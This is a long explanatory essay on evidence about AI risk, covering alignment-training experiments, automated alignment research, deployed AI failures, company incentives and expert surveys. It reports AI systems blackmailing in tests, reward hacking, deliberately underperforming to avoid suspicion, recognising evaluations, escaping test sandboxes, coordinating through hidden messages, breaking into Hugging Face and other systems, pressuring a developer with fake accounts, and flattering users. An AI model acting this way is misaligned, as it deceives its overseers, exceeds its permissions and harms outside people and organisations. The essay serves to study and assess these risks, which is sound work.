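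Kutasov and colleagues think the model originally misbehaved because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training another model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few if any of the stories resembled the test. In a further experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

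These findings support the optimists' hope that models can learn decent values from text. But training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A company that trains on its own tests could therefore lose its best warning of a problem without fixing the problem.

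Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In a December 2026 update on its priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character often affects only a narrow range of situations. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some training methods generalize far better than others. But Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited number of situations, mostly on older and smaller models. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in training that encouraged it.

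Training on data with a narrow flaw sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether this could be predicted. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and asked leading AI models to predict which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour would increase. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51 percent. A purpose-built system that combined an AI's analysis of the data with statistics from earlier training runs reached 69.7 percent.

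That is real progress, but a developer using the system would still be wrong about three times in ten. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for how a model acts. When they used the system to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, models usually did better on these questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

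### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research, safety methods might improve as fast as capability. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes a test of this idea. Agents running on Claude tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception, in other models without making those models less capable. They succeeded on all ten, and for deception they closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and the target.

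Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to work on the same failures. The researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones, closing only 20 percent of the deception gap. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The best automated methods also worked on tests that the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. Direct training on the blackmail scenarios had failed this kind of check.

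Eight hours is a short time for research, and the agents could test one idea after another against a score. More importantly, people already knew how to measure all ten failures. For a superintelligence, the hardest failures may be those that nobody has thought to measure, so agents would have no score to improve.

An agent that maximises a safety score is also pursuing a proxy. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents worked on alignment problems. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise their score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and people who read them often formed mistaken impressions.

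*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. The paper focuses on the final safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation of AI is to be dangerous. Suppose agents produce 100 research results, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a serious mistake that human reviewers miss. If the mistakes are independent, five results will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.6 percent. If the agents share a blind spot, the mistakes could all bias the assessment in the same direction, and having one agent check another's work would not reveal them.

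### When a model recognises the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that apparently did not. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the test's graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. Both models gave the right answer, but at least the first did so to earn the graders' reward, which is the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

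Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the model mentions the test there. According to Højmark and colleagues, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, although the model never mentioned grading and there was nothing about it in the prompt. In Anthropic's Mythos tests, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

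Researchers have tried to make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining had finished before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it. Højmark and colleagues used fictional documents to give the model the relevant belief beforehand, so the test did not have to state it. Both precautions make recognition less likely, but neither rules it out, and a more capable model will presumably be better at spotting clues its testers missed.

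Artificial scenarios can also exaggerate the danger. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story. Li and colleagues built loopholes into their scenarios and warn that their results do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real work. Test scores can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and researchers often cannot tell which.

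A perfect record on a realistic test gives only limited reassurance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in any of the 40 scenarios, but Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate in such scenarios could be almost 9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million cases, researchers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. A widely used system may take far more actions than that, and even one failure by a superintelligence might be too many.

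The comparisons between smaller and larger models also cover a narrow range. The larger gpt-oss model has six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but both are weaker than people at many things, and falsifying a spreadsheet would not have let either escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive change comes when a machine can win a conflict with people, and no experiment has yet put a model in that position. Giving a model a real opportunity to win would be too dangerous. Researchers can instead tell a model that it has the opportunity, but a model that realizes this is false may respond differently from one that really has it.

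## What AI systems in use show about benefits, failures and company incentives

Outside the laboratory, more than a billion people now use AI, and its successes and failures have real consequences for them.

### Revenue and benefit

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing.

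Customers' spending on AI suggests that they find it useful, but revenue is a poor measure of how much they gain. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, so customers pay for the amount of text a model processes, whether or not the work is any good. If one agent repairs a program in 10,000 tokens and another needs 100,000, the second brings in ten times as much revenue for the same repair at the same price per token. Price cuts can lower revenue while benefiting customers. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

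Revenue also leaves out effects on people outside the sale, such as the victim of a scam that someone wrote with a model's help. To measure benefit, researchers have to compare people who have an AI system with similar people who do not.

### Driving and teaching

Waymo's driverless cars can be compared fairly well with human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable. But its cars would still be safer unless it overstated the human crash rate by a factor of more than five.

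The same cars can still fail badly in unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The mistake was easy to correct because a regulator noticed the problem, the company obeyed, and the cars had no way to resist.

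The evidence on teaching is more mixed. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
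| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 Tennessee middle schools | Seldom, alongside Khan Academy's online exercises | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, 30 instructors at a US university | As part of their course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. The best result comes from a company testing its own product, but it is a large effect for eight weeks, equal to more than a year of typical progress. Perhaps the teachers in Sierra Leone kept students working on the problems, while some university students used the tutor to avoid the work. This is only a guess, because the trials differ in so many ways.

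A company could have sold the same tutor in all three places and made money in each, without being able to tell from its revenue that students in one of them were learning less.

### Chatbots that please their users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them much too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Early trials with users went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

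The proxy objective that failed here was users' approval, and it failed in one of the world's most popular products. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users complained. Nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime, and milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants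 to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

These are allegations, and the number of tragedies does not by itself show how many a chatbot caused, because some of a billion users would have been in crisis without it. But with that many users, even a rare failure can hurt many people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a million, a billion users would include a thousand victims.

Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, was once worth more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, that the service would continue, and that the sale would exclude the accounts of under-18s. If the lawsuits contributed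 to the collapse, it is the kind of penalty that the profit argument predicts, though it came only after users had died.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The best-documented cases of agents going beyond what their developers intended come from tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI, models taking such a test in July 2026 got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

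*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on a real company. No one had told them to cooperate. Laboratory scenarios had not prepared anyone for reward hacking on this scale.

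OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the guardrails on its products would have detected the behaviour. It worked with Hugging Face on the repairs and is strengthening the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. The agents had also used login details that other organisations had accidentally left exposed, so the harm spread beyond one company.

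Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come before a catastrophe and give people time to react. Smaller accidents did come before the Hugging Face breach, but they did not prevent that more serious failure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

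Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the simulation connected to the real internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected, which lets them fix the security flaws but doesn't undo the intrusions.

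Claude may have believed that these targets were imaginary, which makes the four incidents weaker evidence of bad intent. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is harder to explain this way, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model, Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

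The measured rate of such behaviour depends heavily on which cases are counted. After the first four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no others as serious, a rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts. In AISI's test the rate was one run in five. The lower rate is mainly due to the fact that Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the transcripts. The higher rate is more relevant to a superintelligence, which would have opportunities almost everywhere, although it comes from a small test of a single model with its usual safeguards off.

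Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, earlier models have given little sign of severe misalignment, and monitoring would probably catch a model that tried to cause harm.

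Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version leaves out also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

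For forecasting what more capable systems will do, the reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1 percent chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it. The total risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model is just as well aligned and just as closely watched, but has an 80 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 4 percent, or 80 times as high. The first model's risk was low mainly because it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, and that protection weakens as models become more capable.

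METR's other reviews suggest that this protection is already weakening. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR based its confidence mostly on later evidence that the model could not do the work. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, including a staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a no. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the risk from the company's July models low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

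One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would be a particular problem for an argument that relies on the behaviour of earlier models.

### Does profit make companies careful?

AI companies sometimes give up money for safety, even though the profit argument predicts care mainly where carelessness would lose them customers. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, criticised Anthropic's record. Amodei replied with a list of steps that he said had been very costly, including delaying the Mythos model, blocking many biology questions, supporting a California safety law, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic also has an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. After the summer's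 incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

These steps count in the companies' favour, but they do little to support the argument that profit makes AI safe. Amodei presents the steps as ones Anthropic took despite their commercial cost, and the delay would have been little sacrifice if customers had been demanding it. Safety therefore depended on the company's leaders, its staff and the threat of regulation. Leaders can change their minds, and enough financial pressure may force them to.

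Calvin's list includes several steps in the other direction. Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it also said that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Amodei says the policy change was necessary for flexibility and accepts that the company could have handled the letter better.

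Lapses have also occurred where customers would not have noticed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap, which ended in April 2026. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

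Internal models may become more important. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous, some are from outside the two companies, and those inside may not be typical of the staff. But they are numerous, and the employees among them are questioning their own employers' interests.

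One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only the models' output. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but the companies would still be tempted to use the models themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects its models soon to accelerate AI development "dramatically". A company could therefore profit from an internal model by having it build the next one, and there would be no buyers to complain if the model behaved badly. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for some of the research tasks that its models now carry out automatically.

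OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Some employees doubt such assurances. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded staff to leave. Resignations draw public attention to a problem, but they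 also remove the people most likely to object to a company's next risky decision.

### Asking rivals to slow down together

The leaders of these companies have said that competition makes caution difficult. Amodei published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

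A simple example shows why a company might want its rivals to slow down too. Suppose two companies would each earn $50 billion if both stayed at full speed and $45 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed down, it would earn $10 billion and its rival $80 billion. Each company then earns more by staying at full speed, whatever the other does, even if both would give up $5 billion for a safer result. Profit alone would not lead them to that result, so they would need an agreement.

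Competition law makes such an agreement risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

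The subscribers have a point, whatever a court decides. Anthropic gave customers $600 million in price cuts and discounts in a single quarter, and companies that had agreed to compete less might not have done so. A slowdown could both make people safer and protect profits, so a company's call for one doesn't prove good motives. Outsiders would more easily trust an agreement that a government had approved and could inspect. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do.

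### What companies choose to disclose

The public learns about many AI failures only because someone chose to disclose them. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had breached its defences. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed the breach.

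Companies can also overlook their own incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. The fourth happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August, while gathering material for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts makes it less likely that others remain, but it relied partly on Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This method would be unreliable if a model were inclined to hide misconduct by similar models.

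Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but the company sets the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review or removed parts of it, but did neither. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden evidence, but readers cannot check how well that evidence supports those conclusions.

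Cotra thinks a more basic problem than secrecy is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Complete openness would therefore help outsiders judge the existing evidence, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

### From weaker machines to stronger ones

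A long record is most useful when the future resembles the past. Waymo's figures are good evidence about next year's injuries, because another 270 million miles on the same streets would probably go much like the last 270 million, but they are poor evidence about a type of construction closure that the cars have rarely encountered. Superintelligence would change conditions far more than a road closure does, because the machine would have options that no earlier machine had.

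The change that matters most is machines becoming strong enough to take power. Suppose someone thinks training is equally likely to produce machines with a lasting aversion to taking power or machines that behave well only while they are too weak to succeed. Weak machines would behave well in either case, so a billion uneventful conversations would leave those odds unchanged. Those conversations would, however, be strong evidence against other possibilities that once seemed plausible, such as machines that are openly hostile or too unreliable to be useful.

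A bad record can be more informative than a good one. Agents that broke into a stranger's computers to cheat on a test had no firm aversion to crossing boundaries, at least in that setting. Stealing test answers is much less extreme than seizing power, and nothing suggests that these agents were pursuing anything beyond a high score. Still, anyone who expects training to produce a reliable aversion has to explain why training failed to do so in this easier case.

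The incidents also show how quickly people respond, which may change less with stronger systems than the machines' behaviour will. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, because millions of users could see the fault. About seven weeks passed between the first signs of escaping agents and a public explanation, and by then the agents had attacked another company. The delay was tolerable because those agents had no plan beyond the test. If future systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei expects, each could do between one and thirteen years of human work in seven weeks.

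## Surveys, forecasts and studies of why experts disagree

Researchers have asked AI developers and forecasters with good track records to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Their answers range from almost zero to almost certain.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the best-known survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. About 15 percent of those contacted took part, which is typical for a large survey of experts.

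In one question, participants had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which comes close to superintelligence. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability was 10 percent for an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. The mean for the extremely bad outcome was higher, at 9 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. One participant in ten gave that outcome a probability of 25 percent or more.

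About 68 percent of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most of the researchers therefore belonged to neither of the camps that dominate the public debate. The question did not mention whether people would stay in charge, so the optimists did not necessarily expect that they would.

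Participants also judged whether some AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. They considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait to which the median participant gave less than an even chance. Most participants evidently did not regard power-seeking as the normal result of building capable machines.

### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues also had each participant answer one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares these questions with the one about long-run outcomes.

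| What participants estimated | Participants | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, once machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

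Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the last probability cannot logically be higher than the second. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

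Forecasts of timing were even more sensitive to how the question was worded. Participants gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, but they put the same chance for all *occupations* at 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. People asked to name a date for a given probability expected machines to reach this level in 17 years, while people asked to name a probability for a given date expected 34.

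In the October 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an extreme example from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of some other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed by how a question is asked because they are used to numbers.

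Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the survey's framing and argue that focusing too much on speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their objection to the framing has some merit, since the direct questions mention only disaster and produce higher mean estimates. But the question about long-run outcomes offered good and bad possibilities equally, and its median answer was still 5 percent.

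The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers took the danger seriously before the latest advances. It is too imprecise to distinguish a 4 percent risk from a 6 percent risk, a distinction Jones's model might require. Carlsmith's original calculation also came to about 5 percent, but the agreement means little because a change of wording can double the survey's median.

### Surveys since 2023

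Researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. According to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers in a new survey now favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The difference suggests that caution has become more common, but it does not measure exactly how far opinion has moved because the two surveys asked different questions.

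Employees of AI companies have also become more outspoken. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them warned of "a real risk" that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The petition shows that this worry is common among people who build these systems, but not how many of their colleagues disagreed or declined to sign.

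The worry extends to people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed 111 of them. According to the accompanying announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, which its lead author believes would have influenced the answers.

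*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one of Grace and colleagues' questions. Their agreement adds almost nothing to the human estimates, because the models learned from human writing that includes those estimates, and developers trained them further on how to answer sensitive questions.

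### Specialists and general forecasters

Knowing how AI works is different from being good at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
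|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. However, the AI experts' interval is very wide and overlaps slightly with the superforecasters', so the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

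Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, such as the results of elections. Nobody can build a similar record on human extinction. Survival until 2100 would be only 1.03 times as likely under an estimate of 0.38 percent as under one of 3 percent (0.9962 ÷ 0.97), so it would barely favor the lower estimate, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their habits of reasoning seriously, but it can't show that 0.38 percent is the better estimate.

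The institute later brought sceptics and worried experts together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that months of structured discussion produced little convergence. Each side had plenty of time to point out any important fact the other had overlooked, so the disagreement probably came from different assumptions about machines that do not exist yet, which the available evidence could not settle.

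In the newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about major harm caused by AI, which includes events far short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by then. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

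On this question, superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, so their low estimate of the chance of extinction cannot come from a belief that AI is harmless. They seem to doubt that a serious failure would grow until it killed everyone. That is close to the step on which Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most.

The institute's forecasters also thought a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely if capabilities advanced rapidly as if they advanced slowly, so an estimate of risk depends heavily on an estimate of speed. Suppose a forecaster first thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress and an 80 percent chance of slow progress. If the forecaster later reverses those figures, the overall estimate of risk becomes 2.3 times as high, even if the forecaster still thinks each speed is as dangerous as before.

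### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Some forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can already be checked. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, participants estimated when AI would manage 39 particular tasks. They gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of being able to solve long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years.

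In November 2026, only three years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A month earlier, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman had described the shock to the profession in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He cites an article in *Le Monde* whose headline quotes the complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research".

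The survey participants also misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. They worked on AI every day, and the questions were about abilities that are much easier to define than a machine's goals.

Experts do not always underestimate the pace of progress. Eighteen tasks appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, and the 2023 participants gave later dates for 15 of them, which made many of the 2016 forecasts look too optimistic. But forecast dates for general human-level AI have recently moved much earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for artificial general intelligence went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Stephanie Chan, who signed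 *Pacing the Frontier*, writes that the technology has kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions".

The next major test concerns machines that improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts cover different events, and Clark's company stands to gain from the one he predicts, but his deadline is close enough that people will soon be able to judge his prediction.

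Experts who misjudged the pace of AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2047 might now raise their estimate of the risk because they had counted on two more decades of safety research, or lower it because today's chatbots are usually much easier to direct than they had expected. The 2023 estimates are best read as a record of opinion at the time. Quoting them as current requires a reason to think the last three years would have left them unchanged.

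### Individual estimates

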